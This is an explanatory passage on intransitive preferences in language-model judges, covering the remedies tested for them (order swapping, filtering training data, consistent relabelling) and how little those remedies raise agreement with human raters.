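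The judge may not be choosing at random between nearly tied outputs, because Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its replies. Its choices may instead depend on details that have nothing to do with quality and vary from pair to pair.

Researchers could retest the triples that formed a cycle, changing irrelevant details of the prompt. A judge that in effect flips coins would repeat the same cycle one time in eight, while one with a stable intransitive preference would repeat it almost every time. In Wasson and colleagues' study of moral choices, two models produced the same cycle in both orders, which is better evidence of intransitive preferences than a high cycle rate among close items.

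### Whether the remedies improve accuracy

Comparing each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because averaging the two results created so many ties.

Evidence also suggests that judging each pair in both orders makes rankings more accurate. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used five language models to rank summaries by coherence, with a sorting procedure that relies on transitivity to skip some comparisons. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders raised the correlation with human rankings by 1.2 to 4.1 points, and the model whose verdicts depended least on order improved the least. Averaging requires twice as many calls, and the second call may reduce noise as well as position effects.

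**Filtering training data.** Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, trained a small judge on verdicts from a larger one, Qwen2.5-Max. Before training, they grouped answers much as Karnysheva and colleagues do, putting two answers together if a chain of wins or ties leads from each to the other. They then ordered the answers within each group by their results and discarded the verdicts that conflicted with this order, about a fifth of the data.

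Their measure of non-transitivity is the share of answers in such groups, excluding groups in which every pair ties. It was 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. The measure can be high even when there are no cycles of strict preferences. For example, the five answers from the judge with a threshold of 1 have no such cycles but would score 100%.

Filtering reduced the measure for the trained judges from 64.3% to 50.5% on average, and removing a random fifth of the data didn't have the same effect. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of roughly four questions out of about 650. There is little evidence that filtering made the judges more accurate, although it clearly made them more orderly.

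Liu and colleagues replaced the training labels with a fully consistent set. They took human comparisons of summaries, reversed 10% of them at random to simulate errors, and ranked the summaries by wins minus losses. They then used the ranking to generate new comparisons that contained no cycles, and trained Llama 3 8B on them.

Training on the new labels, rather than on the data that still contained the errors, raised the share of five-item sets without a cycle from 91.9% to 95.4%. A judge choosing at random would score 11.7%. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two items were shown in the opposite order also rose, from 88.4% to 91.2%. But agreement with human judgements went from 70.3% to 70.1%. The new labels made the judge more consistent but not more accurate, even though the researchers had added errors for the method to correct.

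Reasoning before a verdict can make a judge less transitive even as it agrees more with humans. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V2 to reason before comparing summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 93.1% to 79.4%, but agreement with humans rose from 72.7% to 74.9%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the largest gain in agreement with human rankings came from correcting for answer length, which halved the number of misordered pairs under a fixed baseline. A preference for longer answers is a serious error in a judge, but it is transitive, so a test for cycles would not detect it.
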